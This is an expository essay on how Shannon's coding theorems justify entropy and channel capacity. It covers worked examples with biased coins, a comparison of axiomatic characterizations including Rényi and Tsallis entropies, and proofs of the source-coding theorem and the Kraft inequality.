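# How the coding theorems justify entropy and channel capacity

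## Messages, channels and codes: the terms of the two theorems

Information theory is the mathematical study of storing and sending messages. Its two central tasks are compression, which means recording a message in as few symbols as possible, and reliable transmission, which means getting a message intact over a line that garbles part of what it carries. The field began with Claude Shannon's 1948 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Shannon gave formulas for entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a random stream of symbols, and channel capacity, which measures how much a noisy line can convey. He then proved that entropy is the limit of compression and that capacity is the limit of reliable transmission. He regarded these results, more than any intuitive appeal of the formulas, as the reason to accept the definitions. One can hold other definitions to the same standard, including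 recent attempts to define optimization and agency mathematically.

In *Transmission of Information* (1928), the Bell engineer Ralph Hartley measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages. His measure gave likely and unlikely messages equal weight, and he assumed there was no outside interference. Shannon started from this measure and set out to account for noise in the channel and for the savings possible when some messages are more probable than others.

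### Why a logarithm, and what a bit is

A telegraph operator who chooses one of s symbols n times can send any of sⁿ different sequences. The cable transmits a sequence the same way whatever it means. Hartley imagined replacing the operator with a machine that set the key according to where a ball rolled, and noted that someone who did not know Morse code could read off the symbols equally well in either case. Shannon also disregarded meaning. A designer does not know in advance which message a customer will send, so the system has to work for every possible message.

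The number sⁿ is a clumsy measure of information, though, because it grows too fast. *Information*, an introductory article from the mathematics magazine Plus, illustrates this with strings of coin flips. Adding a third flip raises the number of possible strings by 4, while adding an eleventh raises it by 1,024, even though the eleventh flip is no harder to send than the third.

Hartley therefore asked for a measure with two properties. It should be proportional to the number of selections, so that n selections carry an amount Kn, where K depends only on the number of symbols s. It should also have the same value for any two systems that allow the same number of sequences. Four selections from two symbols give 16 sequences, and so do two selections from four symbols, so K for four symbols must be twice K for two. In general, whenever s₁ⁿ¹ = s₂ⁿ², the measure must satisfy K₁n₁ = K₂n₂. Taking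 logarithms of the first equation gives n₁ log s₁ = n₂ log s₂, so both properties hold only if K is proportional to log s. The information in n selections is then n log s, which is the logarithm of sⁿ.

The base of the logarithm fixes the unit. With base 2 the unit is the bit, a word Shannon credited to the statistician J. W. Tukey. A choice between two equally likely possibilities carries one bit, and a choice among the 32 symbols of a teletype machine carries five, since 2⁵ = 32. Pinkard and Waller (2022) explain in *A visual introduction to information theory* that a person gains one bit each time they rule out half of the remaining probability.

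"Bit" can mean a unit of information or a binary digit, the 0 or 1 that a computer stores. A binary digit can carry less than one bit of information. A compressor's rate is the number of binary digits it uses per symbol, while entropy is the value of a formula, so the two can differ even though both are expressed in bits.

### Sources and entropy

A source is a random process that produces the symbols of a message. English text is a complicated source, in which E appears more often than Q, and TH more often than XP. Telegraphers used the differences in letter frequency long before there was a theory, by giving E the shortest signal, a single dot. In the simplest sources, unlike English, each symbol is chosen independently of the others, always with the same probabilities, as in repeated coin flips.

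Suppose one coin is fair and another shows heads only 1% of the time. A typical run of the second coin is a long string of tails with an occasional head. Hartley's measure assigns one bit to each flip of either coin, because each flip has two possible outcomes.

Shannon's formula can. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The entropy of a source is the average of this quantity over the outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs:

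H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For the fair coin, heads and tails carry log₂ 2 = 1 bit each, and the entropy is 1 bit per flip. For the second coin, heads carries log₂ 100, about 6.64 bits, and tails carries log₂(1/0.99), about 0.0145 bits. The average is

0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145 ≈ 0.081 bits per flip.

Heads is very informative but rare. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log₂ s, when all s symbols are equally likely. Hartley's measure is the special case of entropy for equally likely symbols. Shannon also showed that, apart from the choice of unit, the entropy formula is the only one that meets three plausible requirements for a measure of uncertainty.

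### Codes that compress

A code is a rule for turning messages into strings of symbols, together with a rule for turning the strings back into messages. Shannon gave an example for a source with four letters, A, B, C and D, whose probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. In his code, A is 0, B is 10, C is 110 and D is 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a long string into letters without spaces between the codewords. The average length is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 3 = 7/4 binary digits per letter, compared with 2 for a code that gives every letter two digits. The entropy of the source is also 7/4 bits per letter.

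That agreement depends partly on the choice of numbers. Every probability in the example is a power of one half, so log₂(1/p) is always a whole number and a codeword can have exactly that length. For the 1%-heads coin, log₂(1/p) is not a whole number for either outcome. A code that encodes one flip at a time needs at least one binary digit per flip, which saves nothing. To do better, the code has to encode many flips together.

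Csiszár and Körner set up the general case in their standard textbook, *Information Theory*. A block code turns each block of k source symbols into n binary digits, and a decoder turns the n digits back into k symbols. The block length is k, and the rate is n/k. The error probability is the chance that the decoder's output differs anywhere from the original block. If n is less than k, there are fewer binary strings than possible blocks, so the decoder must get some blocks wrong. A sensible designer chooses the code so that these blocks are improbable ones.

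With the 1%-heads coin this works well even for short blocks. Ten flips can fall in 1,024 ways, but only 11 of those ways contain at most one head. Four binary digits are enough to number the 11, at a rate of 0.4, and the code fails only when two or more heads turn up. Longer blocks do better still:

| Flips per block | Blocks the code preserves | Binary digits | Rate (bits per flip) | Error probability |
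|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both outcomes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | at most 1 head (11 blocks) | 4 | 0.40 | 0.43% |
| 100 | at most 4 heads (4,087,976 blocks) | 22 | 0.22 | 0.34% |

Going from ten flips to a hundred nearly halves the rate and also lowers the chance of an error, even though a single wrong flip among the hundred now counts as an error. How much further the rate can fall is a question about codes, and so far it has not involved entropy.

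### Channels that make errors

A channel is a device that turns each sent symbol into a received one, with given probabilities of error. In the standard small example, the channel carries binary digits and flips each one independently with probability 1%, so that a 0 arrives as a 1 or a 1 as a 0.

Unlike a source code, which shortens the message, a channel code adds symbols that help the receiver correct errors. The crudest method is to send every digit three times and have the receiver take a majority vote. The block length is then 3 channel symbols, and the rate, in message bits per channel symbol, is 1/3. A higher rate is better here, unlike in compression. The vote is wrong only if the channel flips at least two of the three copies. If the channel flips each digit independently with probability 1%, this happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the error probability falls to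 about 0.001%, but the rate falls to 1/5.

Counting the correct digits can overstate how much information such a channel conveys, whatever code the sender uses. Shannon considered a line that carries 1,000 digits a second, with 0 and 1 equally likely and 1% of digits wrong. Subtracting the ten expected errors would give 990 bits per second, but he rejected this figure because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the line were so noisy that the output had nothing to do with the input, about half the digits would still be right by chance, and the same subtraction would give 500 bits per second even though the line conveyed no information.

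The right amount to subtract, Shannon argued, is the uncertainty about what was sent that remains once the receiver has seen the output. He called it the equivocation; the usual name now is conditional entropy. For input X and output Y,

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(x|y),

where p(x, y) is the probability that x goes in and y comes out, and p(x|y) is the probability that x went in, given that y came out. In the example, a receiver who sees a 0 knows that the sender's digit was a 0 with probability 99% and a 1 with probability 1%. Those are the odds of the 1%-heads coin, so the equivocation is 0.081 bits per digit, or 81 bits per second, and the line conveys 919 bits per second. The coincidence with the coin has a simple reason: what the receiver lacks is a list of which digits the channel flipped, and that list is itself a run of a 1%-heads coin. On the useless line the equivocation is a full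 bit per digit and nothing gets through.

Subtracting the equivocation from the entropy of the input gives a quantity called mutual information:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

By the rules for joint probabilities, it also has a second form, H(Y) − H(Y|X), in which input and output trade places. The output therefore provides exactly as much information about the input as the input provides about the output.

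Mutual information depends on what the sender feeds into the channel as well as on the channel. Capacity removes that dependence by taking the best case. For a channel that disturbs each symbol independently,

C = max I(X;Y),

with the maximum over all probabilities that the input symbols could have. The second form of the mutual information makes it easy to work out for the 1% channel. Whatever digit goes in, the uncertainty about what comes out is that of the 1%-heads coin, so H(Y|X) is always 0.081. The entropy of the output, H(Y), cannot exceed 1 bit, and it reaches 1 when the inputs are fair coin flips. Hence C = 1 − 0.081 = 0.919 bits per digit. Feeding the 1%-heads coin straight into the same channel gives a mutual information of only about 0.06.

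### A task on one side, a formula on the other

Two kinds of quantity have now appeared, and the whole subject depends on keeping them apart.

The first kind of quantity is operational. It is the best result possible in a stated task, and its definition uses no information formula. Csiszár and Körner state the compression task before they mention entropy. For a tolerated error probability ε and block length k, n(k, ε) is the smallest number of binary digits with which some code keeps its error probability at or below ε. The fewest bits per symbol that suffice is the limit of n(k, ε)/k as k grows. In the channel task, a rate is achievable if there are codes of that rate whose error probability goes to zero as the block length grows. The operational quantity is the least upper bound of the achievable rates.

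The formulas require only probabilities. With a table of logarithms, the entropy of the 1%-heads coin takes a minute to calculate. Finding the operational quantity directly would mean searching through every code of every length. Even if the search covered only codes that turn blocks of 100 flips into 22 binary digits, an encoder could assign any of 2²² codewords to each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible blocks.

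Nothing so far shows that the formulas give the actual limits of coding. The codes in the table brought the rate for the biased coin down to 0.22, and its entropy is 0.081, but the table does not rule out a lowest possible rate of 0.15 or 0.05. Other quantities, like entropy, are zero for a certain outcome and largest for an even one. For example, twice the probability that two flips of the same coin differ is 1 for the fair coin and about 0.04 for the biased one. The arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer entropy to this quantity as the limit of compression. The gap is wider for the channel, where repetition had to drop to a rate of 1/5 to reach an error probability of 0.001%, while the formula gives 0.919.

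Writers use the word "capacity" both for the highest reliable rate and for the maximum of the mutual information, so the difference between them is easy to miss. TU Berlin's *Channel Capacity*, a set of teaching notes, presents the theorem as the link between the two. A coding theorem states that an operational quantity equals a given formula, and its proof has two halves. Achievability shows that codes can come arbitrarily close to the formula's value, so for the 1%-heads coin the rate can fall from 0.22 to just above 0.081 with errors as rare as desired. The converse shows that no code can beat the formula's value and keep its errors rare.

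## Deriving entropy from axioms, and why Shannon did not rely on it

Before proving anything about codes, Shannon gave a different argument for the entropy formula. He listed properties that a measure of uncertainty should have and showed that only one formula has them all. Mathematicians call this kind of proof an axiomatic characterization.

Shannon wanted a function H(p₁, …, pₙ) that would express how uncertain someone is about an outcome when they know only the probabilities. He set three conditions:

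1. H is continuous, so a tiny change in the probabilities never makes it jump.
2. When all n outcomes are equally likely, H grows with n.
3. When a choice breaks down into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of H for the parts, where each part counts in proportion to how often it takes place.

The last condition, the splitting rule, does most of the work. Shannon's example has three outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. One can choose among all three at once. One can also toss a fair coin, stop if it lands heads, and otherwise choose between the remaining two outcomes with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both procedures give the three outcomes the same probabilities, so they should involve the same uncertainty:

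H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) = H(1/2, 1/2) + ½ H(2/3, 1/3)

The second choice has a factor of ½ because it happens only half the time. With the entropy formula, the left side is 0.500 + 0.528 + 0.431 = 1.459 bits, and the right side is 1 + ½ × 0.918 = 1.459 bits.

The rival quantity from the previous section, twice the probability that two independent draws differ, is also continuous and grows with the number of equally likely choices, but it breaks the splitting rule. For these three outcomes it equals 1.222, while the two-stage calculation gives 1 + ½ × 0.889 = 1.444.

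Shannon's Theorem 2 states that the only functions satisfying all three conditions have the form H = −K Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where K is a positive constant that sets the unit.

### How the proof works

The proof, in Shannon's Appendix 2, starts with the case where all outcomes are equally likely. Let A(n) be the value of H for n equally likely outcomes. A choice among sᵐ equally likely outcomes can be split into m successive choices, each among s equally likely outcomes, so the splitting rule gives A(sᵐ) = m A(s).

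This equation and the growth condition together imply that A is a logarithm. For example, 3¹⁰ = 59,049 lies between 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and 2¹⁶ = 65,536. Because A grows with n, 10 A(3) lies between 15 A(2) and 16 A(2), so the ratio A(3)/A(2) is between 1.5 and 1.6. Repeating the comparison with 3¹⁰⁰ narrows the range to between 1.58 and 1.59. Higher powers narrow it further, and only log₂ 3, about 1.585, lies in every range. The same argument works for any two numbers of outcomes, so A(n) = K log n.

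Next come unequal probabilities that are fractions. For 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, imagine six equally likely outcomes sorted into groups of three, two and one. Choosing among the six directly has uncertainty log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits, if K = 1. Choosing a group first and then a member of it has uncertainty

H(1/2, 1/3, 1/6) + ½ log₂ 3 + ⅓ log₂ 2 + ⅙ log₂ 1.

The last three terms add up to 1.126, which leaves H = 2.585 − 1.126 = 1.459 bits. In general, if the groups have n₁, n₂, … members out of N, then pᵢ = nᵢ/N and

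K log N = H(p₁, …, pₙ) + K Σ pᵢ log nᵢ.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, rearranging gives H = −K Σ pᵢ log(nᵢ/N), which is the entropy formula. Because H is continuous and fractions can approximate irrational probabilities as closely as we like, the formula holds for those too.

### "In no way necessary"

Directly after stating the theorem, Shannon wrote that it and its assumptions "are in no way necessary for the present theory." He included it mainly to give his later definitions some plausibility, and he added, "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications."

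Shannon still gave intuition some weight. On the following pages he listed further properties of H that he thought supported it as a reasonable measure, such as the fact that H rises whenever two probabilities move closer together. But he opened the section containing the fundamental theorem for a noiseless channel with the words "We will now justify", and followed them with a theorem about codes.

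Later specialists have mostly agreed with Shannon. Landsman (2026) quotes his remark in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* and comments "We agree!" Campbell (1966), in *Definition of Entropy by Means of a Coding Problem*, complained that the axiomatic characterizations have little apparent connection with the coding theorems.

### Fewer and more natural axioms

Other mathematicians took the theorem more seriously than Shannon did and looked for better axioms. The Soviet mathematician D. K. Faddeev published the best-known result in 1956. In *On Measures of Entropy and Information* (1961), Rényi called Faddeev's set of postulates the simplest. Faddeev's postulates are that the order of the outcomes does not affect H, that H is continuous for two outcomes, that a fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and that the splitting rule holds whenever a single outcome divides into two.

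Without the growth condition, the proof is harder. It needs a lemma from number theory: if f(nm) = f(n) + f(m) for all whole numbers n and m, and f(n+1) − f(n) tends to zero, then f(n) is a constant times log n. Paul Erdős proved this before Faddeev rediscovered it, and Rényi gave a shorter proof.

The list can be shortened further. According to *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the requirement about order is unnecessary if the splitting rule covers every way of dividing outcomes into groups. Csiszár's survey *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (2008) reports that boundedness can replace continuity, but positivity alone is too weak.

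All these versions keep the splitting rule, which is the premise a sceptic would question first. It prescribes a particular way of averaging, and it is less obvious than the other conditions. Aczél, Forte and Ng (1974), in *Why the Shannon and Hartley entropies are 'natural'*, managed without it. They assumed four things:

- Reordering the outcomes changes nothing.
- Adding an outcome of probability zero changes nothing.
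- Two independent experiments together yield the sum of what they yield separately (additivity).
- Two experiments of any kind together never yield more than that sum (subadditivity).

Csiszár considers this the most intuitively appealing result in the literature, but it does not quite single out Shannon's formula. Hartley's measure also satisfies all four conditions, and so does any mixture of the two with non-negative weights. One such mixture is the plain average, which gives the 1%-heads coin 0.54 bits.

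Requiring a measure to be continuous in the probabilities of two outcomes excludes Hartley's measure. For a coin toss, Hartley's measure stays at 1 bit however rare heads becomes, then drops to 0 when heads becomes impossible. Whether it should be excluded depends on what the measure is for. If every possible block must have its own number, with no failures allowed, improbable blocks must be counted too, as they are in Hartley's measure.

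Li, Chen and Asoodeh (2026), in *Lossless Source Coding with Marginal Distribution Constraint*, studied a compression task in which both measures matter. The decoder must recover the source exactly, and each code symbol must follow a prescribed distribution. For long sequences of independent source symbols, they found that the number of code symbols needed per source symbol is the larger of two ratios: the Shannon entropy of the source divided by that of the code symbols, and the same ratio for Hartley's measure. If the decoder may fail with vanishing probability, the number needed is the Shannon ratio alone. A continuity axiom also selects Shannon entropy over Hartley's measure, but it does so in advance and without reference to errors.

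### What additivity alone lets in

Rényi asked what happens if one keeps Faddeev's other postulates but replaces the splitting rule with additivity. The splitting rule implies additivity, as Landsman explains, because for independent experiments the second stage has the same entropy whatever happened in the first. The reverse does not hold. Rényi pointed out that additivity is much weaker and that a whole family of other measures satisfies it:

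H_α = (1/(1 − α)) log₂ Σ pᵢ^α, for α > 0 and α ≠ 1.

This is the Rényi entropy of order α. As α approaches 1, it approaches Shannon's entropy.

The family comes from generalizing the average in Shannon's entropy, which is the ordinary average of log₂(1/p) over the outcomes. Rényi considered averages that transform these values with some function, average the results and then apply the inverse function. Additivity permits only linear functions, which give Shannon's entropy, and exponential ones, which give the other orders. Rényi proved this for a related measure that compares two distributions and conjectured it for entropy. Zoltán Daróczy later proved the conjecture.

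The earlier four-letter source, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, has a Shannon entropy of 1.75 bits. The squares of its probabilities add up to 22/64, so its Rényi entropy of order 2 is log₂(64/22), or about 1.54 bits. Both measures are additive, so two independent letters have 3.50 bits by Shannon's measure and about 3.08 by Rényi's.

Orders close to 0 give values near 2 bits for this source, and very large orders give values near 1 bit. The value falls continuously as the order increases, so additivity allows any value between 1 and 2 bits. Rényi noted that additivity allows other measures too, since an average of several members of the family is also additive.

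Additivity therefore gives no reason to prefer 1.75 to 1.54. Subadditivity does exclude order 2. Suppose two binary symbols are each 1 a quarter of the time but never both 1. The pairs 00, 01 and 10 then have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Rényi entropy of order 2 is 0.68 bits for each symbol and 1.42 bits for the pair, which is more than the sum for the two symbols, 1.36 bits. This is an odd property for a measure of information, and many people would reject the measure because of it.

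But oddness is a matter of judgement, and it doesn't affect how far a source can be compressed. The code in the previous section uses an average of 1.75 binary digits per letter of this source. If 1.54 were the correct figure, a better code should save about a fifth of a digit per letter. Finding out whether such a code exists requires a theorem about codes. For certain other tasks, some of them in random search, a Rényi entropy is the right measure.

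### A rival with a uniqueness theorem of its own

One can also keep the splitting rule and change its weights. Shannon gave a second choice that occurs with probability p the weight p. Havrda and Charvát (1967), in *Quantification Method of Classification Processes*, gave it the weight pᵃ, for a fixed positive number a. They wanted to measure how much a classification, meaning a way of sorting a collection into classes, gains when someone divides one of its classes further.

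Besides the altered rule, they required continuity, a value of 0 for a single class and 1 for two equal classes, and no effect from empty classes. For a ≠ 1, only one function satisfies these conditions:

S_a = (2^(a−1) / (2^(a−1) − 1)) (1 − Σ pᵢᵃ)

Its limit as a approaches 1 is again Shannon's entropy. Physicists call this family Tsallis entropy, after a 1988 paper by Constantino Tsallis.

For a = 2 the formula becomes 2(1 − Σ pᵢ²), which is twice the probability that two independent draws differ. This is the rival quantity that failed Shannon's splitting rule, but it satisfies the altered one. In the example with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the second choice now has weight ¼, and 1 + ¼ × 0.889 = 1.222, as required. This rival to entropy therefore also has a uniqueness theorem, with a proof as sound as Shannon's.

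With the altered weights, entropy is no longer additive. The rule for independent experiments gains an extra term proportional to the product of the two entropies, so two fair coins have S₂ = 1.5 instead of 2. Aczél (1984) wrote of this rule in *Measuring information beyond communication theory*, "I see no natural interpretation."

*Foundations of entropy in complex systems* (2026) treats both families as changes to a single axiom, the one that says how to combine the entropy of one variable with the remaining entropy of another. For the four-letter source, the candidates compare as follows:

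| Measure | One letter | Two independent letters | Properties of Shannon entropy it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 1.75 | 3.50 | none |
| Hartley | 2.00 | 4.00 | continuity, splitting rule |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.54 | 3.08 | subadditivity, splitting rule |
| Tsallis, a = 2 | 1.31 | 1.76 | additivity, splitting rule |

The measures in the last two rows both depend only on Σ pᵢ², so each can be computed from the other, and they always agree about which of two sources is more uncertain. They differ only in scale. Either will do for ranking sources, but a statement about how many binary digits a compressor needs depends entirely on the scale.

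### What the axiomatic work achieved

János Aczél, a leading figure in this research, made a modest case for it. He argued that a good characterization lets researchers check a few simple properties to find out whether an unfamiliar quantity in a new field is Shannon's entropy.

He also saw that a property can be natural in one field and wrong in another. Economists use the entropy formula to measure equality, replacing probabilities with each group's share of total wealth. Adding a group that owns nothing should change this measure, so the axiom that adding an outcome of probability zero leaves entropy unchanged is less appealing here.

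Aczél wrote that new "entropies" were appearing almost daily and that most would in all probability be "completely useless." By his account, many authors inserted extra parameters into a known formula, derived some unremarkable properties of the result, and then proved that those properties characterized it. Such a uniqueness theorem is correct, but it gives the formula no independent support, because the author chose the axioms to fit it.

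Rényi had taken a similar view. Csiszár recounts in *Stochastics*, a history of Hungarian work on information theory, that Rényi thought axioms and applications should be used to check each other. Rényi also held that a quantity deserves to be called an information measure only if it helps to solve concrete problems.

Csiszár's 2008 survey agrees with Shannon that an information measure is justified by "the mathematical theorems, if any, demonstrating its operational significance." Csiszár knew of only two cases in which the axiomatic approach had proved useful. Havrda and Charvát's axioms led to a new measure of practical interest, and Rényi's started research that later found operational meanings for a measure previously of no significance. The subject had since become a branch of functional equations, and he judged that the main results of the preceding thirty years mattered chiefly to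 specialists in that field.

He did credit the axiomatic approach with also being able to prove that measures with certain desirable properties do not exist. For example, Aczél, Forte and Ng showed that every continuous measure satisfying their four conditions is a multiple of Shannon's entropy, so nobody need look for a different one.

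## The source-coding theorem: entropy as the limit of compression

Shannon offered a theorem to "justify our interpretation of H as the rate of generating information." It shows whether any code can store the four-letter source in 1.54 binary digits per letter. The theorem depends on the fact that when a source produces a long message, the probability of that message is almost always close to one particular value.

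### Typical messages

When symbols are independent, the probability of a message is the product of the probabilities of its symbols. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log₂(1/p(message)) = log₂(1/p(x₁)) + log₂(1/p(x₂)) + … + log₂(1/p(x_N))

The information in one symbol has an average value of H, by definition. By the law of large numbers, the average information per symbol in a long message is very likely to be close to H, so a long message of N symbols very likely has a probability near 2^(−NH). For example, eight letters in exactly their expected proportions, such as AAAABBCD, have probability 2⁻¹⁴, which is 2^(−NH) with N = 8 and H = 1.75.

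Shannon's Theorem 3 makes "near" and "very likely" exact. Choose any two small positive numbers, ε and δ. Once N is large enough, the messages divide into two classes. The first has a total probability below ε. Every message in the second satisfies

|log₂(1/p)/N − H| < δ.

Textbooks call the messages in the second class typical.

The 1%-heads coin shows how long a message has to be for its bits per flip to be close to the entropy. A run of 1,000 flips with exactly 10 heads carries 10 × 6.64 + 990 × 0.0145 = 80.8 bits, which is 1,000 times the entropy of one flip. Each additional head adds about 6.6 bits, and the number of heads usually varies by about three either way. About 92% of runs have between 5 and 15 heads and carry between 0.048 and 0.114 bits per flip, still a wide range around the entropy of 0.081. With a million flips, 99.7% of runs carry between 0.079 and 0.083 bits per flip.

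The most probable run, all tails, is not typical. With 1,000 flips, it turns up about once in 23,000 attempts. Each run with 10 heads is far less probable, but there are about 2⁷⁸ of them, and together they account for an eighth of the probability.

Preskill (2016), in *Quantum Shannon Theory*, derives upper and lower bounds on the number of typical messages. Each has a probability of at least 2^(−N(H+δ)), and probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(N(H+δ)) of them. Each also has a probability of at most 2^(−N(H−δ)), and their probabilities add up to at least 1 − ε, so there are at least (1 − ε)2^(N(H−δ)). A million flips have 2^1,000,000 possible outcomes, but fewer than 2^83,000 of them account for 99.7% of the probability.

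### Why block codes can reach H but not beat it

Achievability follows from the upper bound on the number of typical messages. If each typical message is assigned its own binary number, the code needs about N(H + δ) digits and fails only on atypical messages, whose total probability is below ε. Since ε and δ can be arbitrarily small, the rate can come arbitrarily close to H while the probability of error approaches zero.

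For the converse, suppose a code uses only N(H − δ′) digits, where δ′ is larger than δ. It has 2^(N(H−δ′)) different strings, so it can preserve at most that many messages. Each typical message among them has a probability of at most 2^(−N(H−δ)). Even if the code somehow preserved every atypical message as well, its chance of success would be no more than

2^(−N(δ′−δ)) + ε.

Both terms approach zero as N grows, so a code that uses fewer bits than the entropy almost always fails when N is large. Suppose a code stores a million flips of the biased coin in 70,000 bits, when the entropy is about 80,800 bits. It can preserve at most 2^70,000 runs, and a typical run has a probability below 2^−78,800, so the typical runs it preserves have a total probability of less than 2^−8,800. Atypical runs occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the code succeeds at most about 0.3% of the time, whichever runs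 it preserves.

### The share of messages does not matter

A designer might accept failure on half of all messages, or might insist on preserving 99% of them. One would expect the limit of compression to depend on this choice. Shannon's Theorem 4 shows that it does not. List the messages of length N from the most probable to the least, and let n(q) be the number needed to reach a total probability of q. Then

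log₂ n(q)/N → H as N grows, for every q strictly between 0 and 1.

*Finite-Blocklength Information Theory* (2025) likewise describes the best fixed-length code as one that gives a separate string to each of the most probable messages. This code therefore needs essentially log₂ n(q) digits, rounded up.

Csiszár and Körner prove the limit with a short argument. It starts with any set of messages whose total probability is at least 1 − ε, where ε is now any fixed number below 1. If the messages are long enough, the typical members of the set have a total probability of at least (1 − ε)/2, because typical messages together have nearly all the probability. Each of these members has a probability of at most 2^(−N(H−δ)), so the set has at least ½(1 − ε)2^(N(H−δ)) members. The factor ½(1 − ε) changes the total number of digits by a fixed amount, so its effect per symbol approaches zero as N grows.

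The limit is the same for every share, but short messages can be far from it in either direction. For the 1%-heads coin, the best codes need the following rates:

| Share of probability preserved | Digits per flip, 1,000 flips | Digits per flip, 1,000,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| 99% | 0.126 | 0.082 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At 1,000 flips, a code can use much less than 0.081 digits per flip if it may fail nine times in ten. By a million flips, this advantage has almost disappeared. The last row stays at Hartley's measure, one digit per flip, because the code may never fail. This is why Theorem 4 excludes q = 1.

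Kontoyiannis and Verdú (2012), in *Lossless Data Compression at Finite Blocklengths*, give an approximation for the number of digits the best code needs when symbols are independent:

NH + zσ√N − ½ log₂ N

Here σ is the standard deviation of the information in one symbol, about 0.66 bits for this coin. The number z is chosen so that a normally distributed quantity lies more than z standard deviations above its mean with probability equal to the tolerated chance of failure. If the code may fail on 0.33% of runs of 1,000 flips, z is about 2.72, and the approximation gives 80.8 + 56.7 − 5.0 = 132.5 digits. A direct count gives 133, enough to number every run with at most 19 heads. The middle term accounts for most of the excess over 81, because a fixed-length code must have enough codewords for runs with unusually many heads. The excess per flip falls only in proportion to 1/√N.

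### Codes that never fail

Shannon stated his main result, Theorem 9, for a line that makes no errors. If the source has entropy H bits per symbol and the line can carry C bits per second, some code sends symbols at an average rate as close as desired to C/H per second, but no code can exceed C/H. A line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second can convey up to 571 letters a second from the four-letter source, or about 12,400 flips of the biased coin.

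This theorem requires the receiver to recover every message, including the atypical ones. Shannon's first proof gives short strings to the probable messages and longer, specially marked strings to the rest. For 1,000 flips, a simple version writes a 0 followed by a 133-digit number if there are at most 19 heads. Otherwise it writes a 1 followed by the 1,000 flips. The long strings are needed so rarely that the average length is only about 137 digits. As blocks grow, the atypical messages add fewer digits per symbol to the average, because their total probability goes to zero while their strings remain at most a fixed number of digits per symbol.

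His second proof constructs a code directly. Arrange the messages in order of decreasing probability. For each one, add up the probabilities of all the messages before it, write the total as a binary fraction, and keep log₂(1/p) digits after the point, rounded up to a whole number. For the four-letter source:

| Letter | Probability | Total before it | In binary | Digits kept | Codeword |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
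| A | 1/2 | 0 | .000 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | .100 | 2 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 3/4 | .110 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 7/8 | .111 | 3 | 111 |

This is the code that averages 1.75 digits per letter. Its output consists of 0s and 1s that are equally likely and independent, so compressing it again would not make it shorter. In *The Transmission of Information*, Robert Fano (1949) presented a very similar method, which Shannon credited as an independent discovery. Fano's method repeatedly splits the list of messages into two groups of nearly equal probability and records each split with one digit.

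### The Kraft inequality and the bounds H and H + 1

The converse for codes with strings of different lengths needs another way of counting. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Consider all binary strings of some great length. A codeword of length ℓ begins a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of them: half of them begin with 0, a quarter with 10, and so on. No long string can begin with two different codewords, so the fractions cannot overlap, and

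Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1.

This is the Kraft inequality. Conversely, any list of lengths that satisfies it belongs to some prefix code. Shorter codewords add more to the sum, which cannot exceed 1. The sum for the four-letter code is already ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1, so a designer can shorten one codeword only by lengthening another.

TU Berlin's *Prefix Codes and Kraft's Inequality* traces the inequality to Leon Kraft's 1949 master's thesis, which Fano supervised. In 1956 Brockway McMillan proved that it holds for every uniquely decodable code, meaning one whose codewords can be run together without ambiguity. Dropping the prefix rule while keeping unique decodability therefore doesn't allow a shorter average codeword length.

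The inequality gives a lower bound on the average length, L = Σ pℓ. A logarithm never rises above its tangent line, so log₂ x ≤ (x − 1)/ln 2 for every positive x. Applying this with x = 2^(−ℓ)/p gives

H − L = Σ p log₂(2^(−ℓ)/p) ≤ (Σ 2^(−ℓ) − 1)/ln 2 ≤ 0.

So L is at least H for every uniquely decodable code. L equals H only if 2^(−ℓ) = p for every symbol, which requires each probability to be a power of one half, as in the four-letter source.

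For other sources, a designer can round log₂(1/p) up to the next whole number and use that as the length. These lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, because each 2^(−ℓ) is no larger than p and the probabilities add up to 1. Rounding adds less than one digit to each codeword, so the best prefix code has

H ≤ L < H + 1.

An excess of one digit may be large compared with H, but it occurs only once per codeword, however many symbols the codeword covers. Chandak (2026), in *Source Coding and Lossless Compression*, treats a block of N independent symbols as one large symbol with entropy NH. The best code for the block averages between NH and NH + 1 digits, or between H and H + 1/N digits per symbol.

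### A thousand flips in short blocks

Short blocks do badly with the 1%-heads coin. The best prefix code for any block comes from Huffman's method, which starts with the two least probable outcomes, merges them into one, and repeats until a single outcome is left. Each merger adds a digit to the codewords of the outcomes involved. The first four rows below come from Huffman codes, and the last two from the bound H + 1/N:

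| Flips per block | Average digits per flip | Average digits for 1,000 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.515 | 515 |
| 3 | 0.353 | 353 |
| 10 | 0.136 | 136 |
| 100 | under 0.091 | under 91 |
| 1,000 | under 0.082 | under 82 |

The entropy of 1,000 flips is 81 bits. Coding them in short blocks takes more digits than that, mainly because every codeword needs at least one whole digit. Ten tails in a row have a probability of 90% and carry only 0.145 bits, but the code must still use a digit for them. The 1,000 flips therefore take at least 100 digits in blocks of ten and at least 500 in blocks of two, even if every flip comes up tails.

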